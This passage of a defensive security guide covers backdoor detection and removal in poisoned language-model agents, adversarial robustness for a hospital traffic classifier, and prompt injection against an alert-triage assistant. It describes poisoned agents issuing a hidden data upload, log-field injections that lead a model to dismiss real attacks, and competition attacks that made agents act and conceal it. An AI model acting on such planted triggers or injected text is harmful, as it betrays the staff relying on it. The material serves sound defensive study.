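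Three defences worked. The first checks every command before it runs. A small classifier screens the commands and passes the most dangerous-looking ones to a language model, which judges whether the user's request justifies them. This caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. It added about half a second per command on average. But all the malicious commands were the same upload, so the detection rate may not hold for other attacks.

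The second defence is to raise the model's temperature, a setting that makes its choices more random, and check whether it produces malicious commands in response to ordinary requests. At the highest setting, the poisoned agents produced the upload in about 2–4% of trials, while agents trained only on clean data never did in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, about 150 trials would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The researchers knew which command to look for, but the hospital would have to recognise an unfamiliar one.

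The third defence is to train a clean model with the same recipe and check whether the suspect model has moved further from the base model than the clean one has. The poisoned models had moved 2.20 and 1.46 times as far, depending on their size. Few buyers could do this, because they would need the publisher's exact recipe and the clean part of its data.

Standard benchmarks did not help detect the poisoning. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter agent scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart. Hughes and colleagues saw shifts of up to 10% on the same benchmark with some of their backdoors and suggest treating such shifts as a warning sign. An unusual score is a reason to investigate, but backdoored models can also score normally.

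### Removing a backdoor

Further training on clean data, the obvious way to remove a detected backdoor, may not work. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that several kinds of safety training failed to remove such backdoors, and that training on adversarial examples made them harder to detect, as Bullwinkel and colleagues recount. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more specialised method that disturbs the model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. This improved removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

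Pruning deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor occupies only a few of them. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads or half of the MLP layers, two main components of a language model. For backdoors that switch off refusals, average attack success fell from about 21% to 10% when they removed attention heads and 7% when they removed MLP layers. The models kept about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Guessing scores about 25% on that test, so the models lost around two fifths of their advantage over guessing. Pruning worked less well on backdoors that make a model's responses negative, and at 90% removal these backdoors fired more often than before.

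Distillation trains a new model on the suspect model's answers to ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the new model can't directly learn the response to it. But the experiments by Draganov and colleagues described earlier showed that a student model can pick up its teacher's hidden preferences from harmless-looking answers, so distillation is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor.

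Selective Amnesia is a method for weakening backdoors in classifiers. The defender first trains the model briefly on clean examples with random labels, which disrupts both its normal task and the backdoor. Training on the correct labels then restores the normal task, but the backdoor should stay weak because the trigger never appears in this data. For the hospital's traffic classifier, it is simpler to discard the model and train a new one on an earlier, trusted set of records.

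Reese and colleagues call removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance "an unsolved scientific problem". Mitigation reduced the threat in TrojAI, but defenders could not be certain that a repaired model was clean.

Finding a trace of the backdoor doesn't show which weights to repair. When Khilar restored every weight the method had scanned to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) likewise found internal features that detect a trigger almost perfectly but don't necessarily control the response. A repair is also hard to test. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) shows that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor, so a model that no longer responds to the known trigger may still respond to another.

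### Backdoors that nobody can detect

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable in principle. In one of their constructions, which works on any classifier, the attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature in the input. If the input carries a signature made with the attacker's secret key, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves as before. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who can only query the classifier cannot feasibly find an input that reveals the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature.

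Someone who can read the weights might detect this construction. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore proved a stronger result for two simple types of two-layer network, in which random numbers set some of the weights. The attacker chooses numbers that look random but hide a backdoor, and no efficient test can distinguish them from truly random ones, even with access to all the weights. As Khilar explains, this result depends on the assumed difficulty of two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis. Later researchers showed that backdoors can also be undetectable in pre-trained image models. For one class of deeper networks, they proved that even unlimited computing power would not help a defender detect the backdoor.

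All of these results assume an attacker who constructs the weights. An attacker who can only poison the training data has to rely on ordinary training to install the backdoor. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that if training can learn a trigger check, a defender with the weights can reconstruct it. If that is right, the theorems matter mainly when the attacker is a dishonest supplier or someone who breaks into the supplier's systems. The theorems don't show that practical backdoors are undetectable, and the scanners above find many of them. The theorems also don't rule out removing a backdoor without first detecting it, or limiting what a compromised model can do.

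### When to accept, restrict or reject a model

The hospital should decide in advance what would count as evidence. In alert triage, the main fear is that the language model will dismiss a real attack. The team can take 300 past alerts about real attacks that the model correctly escalates and insert candidate triggers into them: the scanner's top ten strings, every token in the vocabulary, and the dates, file names and other text that an outsider could place in a log. To save time, it can try each candidate on a few alerts first. The team should run these tests on the quantized version and repeat them on a comparable model from another publisher.

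If the model dismisses none of the 300 alerts when they contain no candidate trigger, the hospital can be 95% confident that the model dismisses fewer than 1% of similar alerts. The test doesn't measure how often the model dismisses alerts that contain a trigger nobody has tried.

| Result of the checks | Decision |
|---|---|
| A candidate repeatedly makes the model dismiss fresh alerts, and the comparison model is unaffected | Reject the model and report it to the publisher and the registry |
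| Many unrelated strings make the model dismiss alerts | Reject it as too easy to manipulate, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor |
| A scanner raises an alarm that the team cannot reproduce | Keep the model off the live system until a different kind of check confirms or explains the alarm |
| The checks find nothing, but someone else trained the model | Restrict it: it may summarise and rank alerts, but it may not close them or run commands, and staff regularly review a sample of those it ranks low |
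| The checks find nothing, and either the hospital trained the model itself from recorded data or a triggered backdoor could do no serious harm | Accept it for unattended use, and repeat the checks after every update |

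## Making classifiers harder to evade

The hospital group trained its traffic classifier on its own recorded data, so it can be fairly sure that the classifier has no backdoor. An intruder can still try to evade it by changing the traffic.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misjudges it, although the correct answer stays the same. Most research on adversarial examples uses images, where "slightly" usually means that no colour value may change by more than a fixed amount. This definition makes defences easy to compare, but it fits network traffic and software badly.

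### Adversarial training

Adversarial training creates adversarial examples while the model is learning and trains the model to classify them correctly. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with the standard formulation:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and f_θ is the model with weights θ. The attacker adds a change δ of size at most ε. The loss L is high when the model's answer is badly wrong. The inner max selects the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer min selects the weights that minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over the training data (E).

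A toy classifier illustrates one training step. Suppose it scores each connection on two measurements, scaled from 0 to 1: the amount of data leaving the network (x₁) and how closely the connection resembles the device's usual traffic (x₂). The score is 3x₁ − 2x₂, and the classifier flags anything above zero. A malicious connection with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.6 scores 0.3, so the classifier flags it.

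1. Find the worst change. If the attacker can move each measurement by up to 0.1, the best choice is to lower x₁ to 0.4 and raise x₂ to 0.7. The score falls to −0.2, and the connection gets through.
2. Train on the changed connection, still labelled malicious. With a common loss function (logistic loss) and a learning rate of 1, the weights move from 3 and −2 to 3.22 and −1.615. The changed connection now scores about 0.16, so the classifier catches it.

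The same step also causes a false alarm. A harmless connection with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.8 scored −0.1 before the update and scores about 0.32 after it. Training on harmless examples moves the weights part of the way back, but avoiding false alarms conflicts with catching attacks wherever harmless connections look like disguised malicious ones.

No simple formula gives the worst change to a neural network's input. The training program approximates it by following the gradient, often for ten small steps, and trims the change back to the limit after each one. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training pass, so training with ten steps and a final weight update takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

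A single-step search takes much less computation than a multi-step one, but it can fail when the limit is large. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared single-step and ten-step training on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. With a limit of 8/255, which lets each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255 change by up to 8, the model trained with a single-step method classified 22.68% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 23.78% for the ten-step model. At 32/255, the single-step model's accuracy fell to zero and the ten-step model's to 4.13%.

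### What ten years of work on images has achieved

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. It reports clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, and robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. According to *Auto-ART*, when AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models, they often measured a robust accuracy more than 10 percentage points below the original figure. The section on testing covers how such errors arise.

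Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared RobustBench's models with ordinary ones. These were the most robust models in July 2026:

| Test set | Limit per colour value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

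Progress has been slow. A 2019 model in RobustBench's installation guide has 59.53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the current leader, from 2024, scores about 16 points higher. No newer model had joined the leaderboard by July 2026, though this may be partly because researchers had stopped submitting them.

The best possible score on CIFAR-10 may also be well below 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson et al. (2024) tested people on attacked images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90%, because some changes within the limit alter a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. The leading model is still about 15 points below human accuracy.

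These scores hold only for the stated limit. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that ten-step training on CIFAR-10 reached 46.95% robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Robust models also do worse on ordinary images. Bunzel compared all 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same or nearly the same architecture, and the robust models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. For the 41 CIFAR-10 models with a direct match, the average loss was 7.9 points. The ordinary models' scores come from earlier publications, so differences in training methods may explain part of the gap.

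The loss of accuracy on clean images has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.56% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.35%. But even the leading robust model on CIFAR-10 makes 6.4 errors per 100 clean images, compared with 0.5 for the best ordinary model. A hospital that adopts a robust classifier therefore accepts more errors in daily use in exchange for protection that matters only during an attack.

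### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, because its search for harmful changes to the input may miss the worst one. Randomized smoothing gives each decision a certificate that sufficiently small changes to the input won't alter it. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority vote. A small change by the attacker barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can shift the vote only slightly.

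Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The vote cannot change for any alteration smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

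The formula comes from the worst possible case. When the attacker moves the input by a distance d, the winner's probability can fall at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), and the runner-up's can rise at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). The two become equal when d = R. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, which the classifier usually scales from 0 to 1. If every value changes by the same amount, a distance of 0.64 allows a change of only about 3/255 each. Changing every value by 8/255, as RobustBench permits, gives a distance of 1.74. Certifying that distance with the same noise would require a pA of about 99.97%.

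The defender also has to estimate pA from a limited number of copies. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 1.23. Certifying a radius of 1.74 at that confidence would take about 27,000 copies, all with the same label. Running a classifier that many times for every connection would be impractical for the hospital.

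More noise can increase the radius, but it also hides details that the classifier needs. The certificate shows only that changes within the radius will not alter the answer, not that the answer is correct, so a confidently wrong answer can have a large radius. The certificate doesn't cover larger changes. It also doesn't protect against poisoned training data, because a smoothed model can repeat a backdoored answer as consistently as a correct one.

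### From pixels to programs and network traffic

An attacker can change every pixel of a picture independently and still have a picture. Altered malware and network traffic, however, have to keep working. For example, an intruder stealing patient records has to get the records out. This leaves the attacker with fewer options in some respects, but the changes still available can be very large.

Suppose the hospital's classifier measures the average gap between packets, and one unit on its scale is 5 seconds. A radius of 0.64 then covers a change of up to 3.2 seconds, provided nothing else changes. A patient attacker can exceed this limit by leaving longer gaps. The certificate also covers combinations of measurements that no real connection could produce. Some measurements, such as the protocol, are categories, and adding a little noise to a category makes no sense.

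Adversarial training adapts more easily. Instead of all changes smaller than ε, the training program searches a list of changes that leave the attack working:

min_θ E [ max_{t ∈ T(x)} L(f_θ(t(x)), y) ]

T(x) is the set of permitted changes to x, and t is one of them. For the hospital, these changes might include delaying packets or adding traffic, within stated bounds. The team should apply the changes to recorded connections and then recompute the measurements, because many of them depend on each other. Adding packets also changes the total size and often the duration. Only malicious examples need to be changed, since ordinary users aren't trying to evade anything. But training on disguised attacks alone tends to raise false alarms, as in the toy example, so the team must keep enough harmless traffic in the training data.

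Malware classifiers have the same problem. Changing one byte can break a program, but an attacker can often add many bytes without affecting what it does. The number of changed bytes is therefore a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

A monotonic classifier can be harder to evade because extra features can raise the malware score but never lower it, so attackers gain nothing by adding harmless-looking content. However, the classifier can't treat any feature as evidence that a file is harmless, which usually means more false alarms. Attackers may also still be able to hide or replace the features that raise the score.

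Smoothing can also work on files if the defender deletes random bytes from each copy instead of adding noise. The certificate then covers a certain number of inserted, deleted or replaced bytes, which are changes an attacker can make to a file. But padding a file is easy, so an attacker may add more bytes than the certificate covers.

The robustness of malware classifiers is harder to measure than that of image classifiers. All four RobustBench tracks that Bunzel examined use images, and a score on images is very weak evidence of robustness on software. Malware studies use different file types, detectors and permitted changes, so their success rates can't be compared directly. A hospital buying a malware detector should ask the vendor for the attack success rate on altered malware that still works, along with the changes the testers allowed and the detector's false-positive rate during the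 test.

### GARD and SABER

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded work on defence and realistic testing. When it announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme, DARPA (2019) noted that existing defences were designed for specific, predefined attacks. GARD was meant to produce defences against broad categories of attack and a theory of why models are vulnerable.

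DARPA's *GARD* lists four public results:

- Armory, a platform for running repeatable tests of defences
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library of attacks and defences
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors in real scenes
- a collection from Google Research of simple example defences on which people can practise evaluation

ART began outside GARD, which later funded its further development (DARPA, 2021). DARPA gave some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office before the programme wound down in fiscal year 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). A DARPA official quoted there called GARD's defences state of the art. However, most of the public results are for testing, and none is the general defence that DARPA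 had hoped for.

A later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), concentrates on attack. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that laboratory researchers usually control the data and have full access to the model, so their results may not predict what an enemy could do in the field. SABER is therefore assembling a red team, a group that imitates an enemy, to attack complete systems. The programme covers classifiers and similar models but not language models. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the programme is "not interested in defense", although its organisers will pass findings on to the teams that own the systems.

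The plan has two nine-month exercises, which programme manager Nathaniel Bastian set out for prospective contractors. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. It may tamper with the surroundings, the sensors, the data feeds or the model, and DARPA will vary how much it knows about the target. The score that Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, proposes for the red team is

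R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C).

This R is unrelated to the certified radius. For the vehicle, P is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the θ values are weights that sum to one. A red team scores well if it does a lot of damage quickly and cheaply. Image leaderboards leave out the attacker's time and money, though these may determine whether an attack is worth trying for a criminal group.

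SABER has published no results showing whether laboratory attacks work in the field. Military Aerospace reported in February that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian argues that testers have focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors and data links around it. The hospital can already use this idea from the programme. An intruder who can switch off a network sensor doesn't need to fool the classifier, so the team should also raise an alarm when expected records stop arriving.

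### Choosing a defence

Three further defences work around the classifier and usually need less retraining.

Before an input reaches the classifier, input cleaning removes details that an attacker could exploit. For images, this may mean blurring the picture or redrawing it with another model. The hospital could rebuild irregular packets in a standard form and discard fields that the sender can fill freely. Cleaning can also remove evidence of an attack, and an attacker who knows how the cleaning works can look for changes that survive it.

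An ensemble combines several models. Suppose either of two detectors can raise the alarm, and each misses 20% of disguised attacks. If their misses are independent, only 4% of these attacks get past both. If both miss the same attacks, 20% still get through. Models trained on the same data often share weaknesses, so the second detector should use different evidence, such as records of programs running on the protected computers. A second detector can also increase false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless activity, and these errors are independent, together they flag 9.75%.

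An ensemble can also reduce the accuracy lost in making a classifier robust. Among the robust CIFAR-10 models, MixedNUTS came closest to the accuracy of the best ordinary model, falling 4.27 points short. It combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, as Bunzel notes.

Rejection means the classifier declines to decide when it is uncertain and passes the case to a person or a slower tool. Rejection works badly against an attacker who can make the classifier confidently wrong. It can also overwhelm reviewers. At a million connections a day, rejecting 0.5% would leave 5,000 cases to check, and an attacker could add more to hide a real intrusion.

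| Defence | Main cost | When it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | About 11 times the training computation with a ten-step search; more errors on ordinary inputs | The team can list realistic changes and generate them automatically |
| Certification by smoothing | Hundreds or thousands of runs per decision; lower accuracy | Decisions are few and important, and the certified distance matches what an attacker can change |
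| Input cleaning | Lost evidence | Attackers control details that legitimate users don't need |
| Ensemble | More computation and often more false alarms | The models use evidence that a single disguise cannot alter |
| Rejection | Staff time or a slower second check | Uncertain cases are rare and something reliable can check them |

For the hospital's classifier, the team should first remove measurements that an intruder can set at will and that add little to accuracy, since this has almost no downside. It can then try adversarial training with realistic delays and added traffic. The classifier is small, so 11 times the usual computation is probably manageable, but the training may cause too many extra false alarms. The team should run the new version beside the old one on live traffic for a few weeks and count the additional alarms before relying on it. Smoothing isn't worthwhile here,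 because its certificate would cover few of the changes an intruder is likely to make.

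## Protecting language models from instructions hidden in their input

When the traffic classifier raises an alert, the hospital's language model reads it along with the log entries behind it. Outsiders can write parts of those entries. The log entry for a failed login includes whatever user name the visitor typed, a web server's log includes the text a browser sends to identify itself, and a mail log includes the subject line. An attacker can use any of these fields for prompt injection, for instance by writing that the alert is a false alarm, and the attack succeeds if the model acts on that text.

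### Why the model can't separate orders from material

The program that runs the assistant joins the hospital's standing instructions, the alert and the log entries into one text. The model receives this text as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all those before it. Special tokens usually mark where the instructions end and the log begins, but the model processes these markers like any other tokens. Training makes the model more likely to follow text in some positions than in others, but no software enforces this. The hospital also cannot stop the log from influencing the answer, because the model has to use the log to produce it.

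Security specialists often compare the problem to SQL injection, where a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that the comparison is dangerous because language models have no equivalent separation. He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into misusing those privileges. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

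An injection can also be a false statement rather than a command. For example, a log field could contain a note that the IT department is testing this machine today. The model may then dismiss the alert, and a defence that looks for commands would miss the injection.

### Marking the untrusted text

The simplest defence is to mark which parts of the model's input are data. The program can put each log entry between labels and state in the standing instructions that nothing between them is an order. A stronger version puts a marker between every two words of the untrusted text, so that all of it is marked as data. David C cites Microsoft's finding that such marking makes prompt injection harder.

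Marking works only to the extent that the model treats marked text as data rather than instructions. An attacker who knows the closing label can write it into a user name so that the text after it appears to be outside the log. The hospital should therefore generate a new random label for each alert and remove anything resembling it from the log text. It should also keep an unmarked copy of the entry, because an analyst may need the exact file name.

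### Training models to rank instructions

Developers also train models to give instructions from some sources priority over others. The operator's standing instructions rank highest, followed by the user's requests, while text from documents and tools has no authority. The training examples contain conflicts between these sources, and the model is rewarded for following the higher-ranked one.

OpenAI generates many of these conflicts with GPT-Red, a language model that it trained to attack other models. This is adversarial training, as described for classifiers, but with written attacks instead of small numerical changes. Developers publish the results of their tests of a new model in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 3.77% of indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own tests, compared with 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra. However,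 these tests also used GPT-Red, so Astra had already been trained against a similar attacker. It did less well against attacks that people had devised in a public competition, as the figures below show.

The hospital can't easily add this training itself, so it depends on the model it chooses. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that open-weight models were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families. These open-weight models included SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injection. Some publishers of open-weight models now commission outside tests. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers injection tests that the security company Gray Swan ran before the model's release. The hospital should look for such results and repeat the tests after fine-tuning or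 quantizing the model.

### Checking what goes in and what comes out

A separate classifier can inspect text before the model acts on it, and another can inspect the actions the model proposes. Anthropic describes both in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. "Probes" flag tool output that looks like an injected instruction. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

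In browser tests with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against the older Claude Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning and no safeguards. With auto mode on, one of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the two layers independently, but the protection is weaker if the same wording can fool both. The system card's injection results also don't give the number of legitimate actions that auto mode blocked.

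False alarms matter more for alert triage than for most uses, because security logs are full of commands, malicious code and threatening text. A filter that rejects suspicious material could hide the evidence the assistant should assess. The hospital should instead use the filter to raise an alert's priority and send it to a person, because there is hardly ever an innocent reason for a user name to contain a message to an AI system.

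A list of forbidden phrases is not enough, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Trained classifiers are harder to evade, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have beaten defences with an originally reported attack success rate of 0%. The next section describes the study of twelve defences on which this point is based.

### Designing the system so that obedience does little harm

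All these layers make the model less likely to obey an injection. Another approach is to assume that it will obey and use ordinary software to limit the consequences. David C names work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach. Their 2025 paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, introduced a system called CaMeL.

Suppose an analyst asks the hospital's assistant to find every machine that contacted the address in an alert and email the list to the analyst on call. CaMeL would handle the request as follows.

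1. A planning model sees the analyst's request and a description of the available tools, but not the alert. It writes a short program: fetch the alert, extract the address, search the connection log, email the result to the analyst on call.
2. An interpreter runs the program line by line. To extract the address, it gives the alert to a separate reading model, which has no tools and must return its answer in a set form, here a network address. The planning model never sees the alert's text.
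3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Anything computed from that value inherits the labels, so the list of machines is marked as depending on both the alert and the connection log.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks rules that the hospital has written in ordinary code. One rule might allow email only to recipients from the analyst's request or the staff directory, and only if they may see the contents.

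Suppose the alert contains an instruction to send the logs to an outsider. The instruction may influence the reading model, but the model can only return a network address, and the program has no step that sends logs outside. If a different program took an email recipient from the alert, the label would show where the recipient came from, and the rule would block the message.

Untrusted text can't add a step to the program or send data anywhere the rules forbid, even if the reading model follows every injected instruction. This guarantee depends on the interpreter and the rules being correct, and on the planning model seeing only trusted text.

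Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks for AI agents. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL completed fewer partly because its planning model has to write its program without seeing the data.

The largest of CaMeL's several gaps is that an injection can still make the reading model return the wrong address or write a misleading summary. If the analyst asks whether an alert is real, the reading model's answer is the whole result, so a false answer involves no forbidden tool call for CaMeL to block. CaMeL would therefore stop an attacker from using the assistant to steal data, but not from making it report a real attack as harmless, which is the hospital's main fear.

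The design is also less suited to investigations, where people often decide what to do next from what they have just read. A CaMeL program can choose between branches written in advance, but it can't add a new step because of something in a log. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules, and if these require human approval too often, staff may start approving everything. Finally, an attacker may learn something from a program's visible behaviour. For example, if the program contacts an outside server once for each matching record, the server's owner can count the records.

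### How often injections succeed

Dziemian and colleagues ran the largest public test described here. In a competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Each attacker controlled one piece of text in a realistic task, such as an email or a code file, and knew exactly which harmful action to cause. In most scenarios, the attacker also had to make the model hide what it had done. One scenario closely resembles alert triage. The attacker had to get an assistant that was checking for urgent email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

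About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so the attackers did not run out of ideas. One template, which presented the task as a simulation with its own controls, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

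Gray Swan, which ran the competition, built a benchmark from attacks that succeeded in it and in later rounds. Developers now report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. The table combines the competition's results with figures from system cards.

| Model and test | Source | Attempts | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, live competition | Dziemian and colleagues | Average per attempt | Not stated | 0.5% |
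| Gemini 2.5 Pro, live competition | Dziemian and colleagues | Average per attempt | Not stated | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, 1,130 selected attacks | Anthropic | 1 / within 15 | Off | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same attacks | Anthropic | 1 / within 15 | Whatever the public service uses | 3.1% / 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,810 selected attacks | OpenAI | Within 15 | Not stated | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same 1,810 attacks | OpenAI | Within 15 | On | 8.5% |
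| Claude Opus 5, coding | Anthropic | 200 per scenario | Off / probes on | 13 / 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | Anthropic | 10 per scenario | Off / auto mode | 11 / 0 of 129 scenarios |

The coding and browser rows show results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it covers.

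An attacker's chance of success can rise sharply with repeated attempts. In the coding test without safeguards, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in almost a third of the scenarios. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% within 200 attempts. If those attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth. Attacks evidently succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so a buyer can't work out the long-run risk from the single-attempt rate and should ask for the success rate over many attempts as well.

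GPT-5.6 Sol has a rate of 20.0% in one company's table and 27.0% in the other's, although both used Gray Swan attacks and allowed 15 attempts. OpenAI's set of attacks was larger and included some from a later round. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, while OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. The 8.5% rates for Astra and Gemini are not comparable, because Astra's allows 15 attempts with attacks already known to work and Gemini's is an average over all the attacks people tried.

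Even the ranking of models by robustness can change from one test to another. In OpenAI's tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Luna was the most robust GPT-5.6 model, with 2.94% of indirect attacks succeeding, and Sol was the least, with 3.77%. On the Gray Swan attacks in Anthropic's table, Sol was the most robust of the three and Luna the least, with 43.9% of attacks on Luna succeeding within 15 attempts.

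The scoring method also affects the measured success rate. In *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, a language-model judge classified 19.6% of attacks as successful, while fixed checks on the same kind of runs classified 15.4% as successful. Injections in the input also lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on ordinary tasks, as graded by the language-model judge, from 77.5% to 62.6%. The hospital should therefore count the real alerts its assistant mishandles under attack, as well as the injections it follows.

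### Can the remaining risk be acceptable?

David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully removed the way SQL injection can be. Marking, training and detection are all attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't make. He advises reducing the likelihood of attacks and the damage they can do, and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He fears a repeat of the SQL injection era, when websites adopted databases faster than they secured them and years of breaches followed.

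Others see the latest results as a turning point. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but notes that OpenAI, too, admitted in December that the problem might never be fully solved. On this view, organisations could tolerate a low enough rate of successful injections, just as they accept that spam filters and staff sometimes fail. Anthropic adds that its tests favour the attacker, who gets many attempts at a known target. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt.

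Both positions accept that some risk remains, but they differ on how much power a model can safely have. The measurements support more optimism than was reasonable a year ago, but they don't settle that question. If the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of real tasks, zero successes is still consistent with attackers succeeding in up to about 2.3% of real tasks, at 95% confidence. In the coding test, the automated attacker had trained against earlier models, not Opus 5, so a fully adapted attacker might do better.

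The optimistic figures also apply poorly to the hospital because they come from commercial models with their developers' own safeguards, while the hospital runs an open-weight model. Criminals can test injections on their own copy of this model, so the hospital would see only those that had already worked on the copy. These may still fail at first, because the criminals don't know the hospital's instructions or tools. The team should therefore treat failed tool calls in the assistant's logs as possible early signs of an attack, as David C recommends.

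### What the assistant may do

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An outsider who can write a user name into a log has no right to search the hospital's records or disconnect its machines, so the assistant shouldn't have these rights while it is reading that log.

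The rule would make the assistant almost useless if applied strictly, because investigating an alert means searching other logs. The hospital can use CaMeL's solution and choose the searches before the model reads anything. Each type of alert triggers a set list of searches. The alert's text supplies only values, such as an address or a time, and software checks them before they are used.

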